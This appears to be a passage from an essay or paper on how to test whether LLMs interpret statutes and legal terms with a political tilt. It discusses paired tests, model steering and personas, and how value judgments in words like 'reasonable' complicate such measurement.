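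The problem is worst in *Bostock*. A researcher could replace the gay worker with one fired for being an evangelical Christian, but the dispute would then be about the word "religion" instead of "sex". The political disagreement was over what "sex" discrimination covers, so changing the worker's identity can't isolate that disagreement.

A paired test is therefore best at detecting favoritism toward a named group. Brudney and Baum's cases mostly involve a choice between readings that help workers or employers in general, and a tilt in that choice is probably what worries critics of chatbots more. For those disputes, a researcher could keep the question fixed and change the model's political leaning, by steering or with a persona, to measure how much the reading changes. To find out whether the unaltered model is tilted, the researcher would still have to compare its answers with those of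 ordinary speakers, preferably with enough people from each party to see whether readings of the clause differ by party.

Lawyers from both political sides could review the paired questions before anyone runs them on a model, and reject any pair in which the swap might change the correct answer. If they reviewed the pairs after seeing the results, each side would have a reason to object only to the pairs whose results it disliked.

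### When the liberal reading is the better one

A count of liberal results can't show a political tilt, because the liberal reading is sometimes correct. When the Italian court upheld a challenge, GPT-4's arguments were about as close to the Court's as to the applicant's, so calling GPT-4's position in those cases biased would mean calling the Court's biased too. When the Court rejected a challenge, GPT-4 departed from it, but someone who thinks the Court got those cases wrong would see this as an improvement. The figures on the justices have the same limitation, since a conservative justice's vote for an employer may fit both the justice's politics and the statute.

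The paired test avoids this problem because it only requires knowing that the correct answer, whatever it is, is the same in both versions. People may never agree on whether fifteen leafleters at a picnic table are an organized event, but the group's identity doesn't justify a 6-point gap between the versions.

Steering and personas don't have this advantage. If a model reads a clause one way when steered left and another way when steered right, either at least one reading is wrong or the clause is open to both. A reading halfway between them isn't necessarily right.

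Some legal terms, such as "reasonable" or "cruel", also call for a value judgment. Kahan and colleagues distinguish political views that intrude on legal reasoning from the moral and political judgments that are a normal part of it, and they fault earlier studies of judges for mixing the two. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the example of bail. A stricter judge jails more people who would have committed no crime, while a more lenient judge releases more who go on to commit one. Judges who agree on every fact can rationally disagree about which error is worse. The review also cites evidence that ideology can distort how judges assess evidence and precedent, which is harder to defend.

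An LLM that decides whether a delay was "reasonable" has to weigh the harm of wrongly excusing a delay against the harm of wrongly condemning one. If it weighs them as a liberal judge would, a conservative can object to its values, but can't prove from the result alone that it misread "reasonable".
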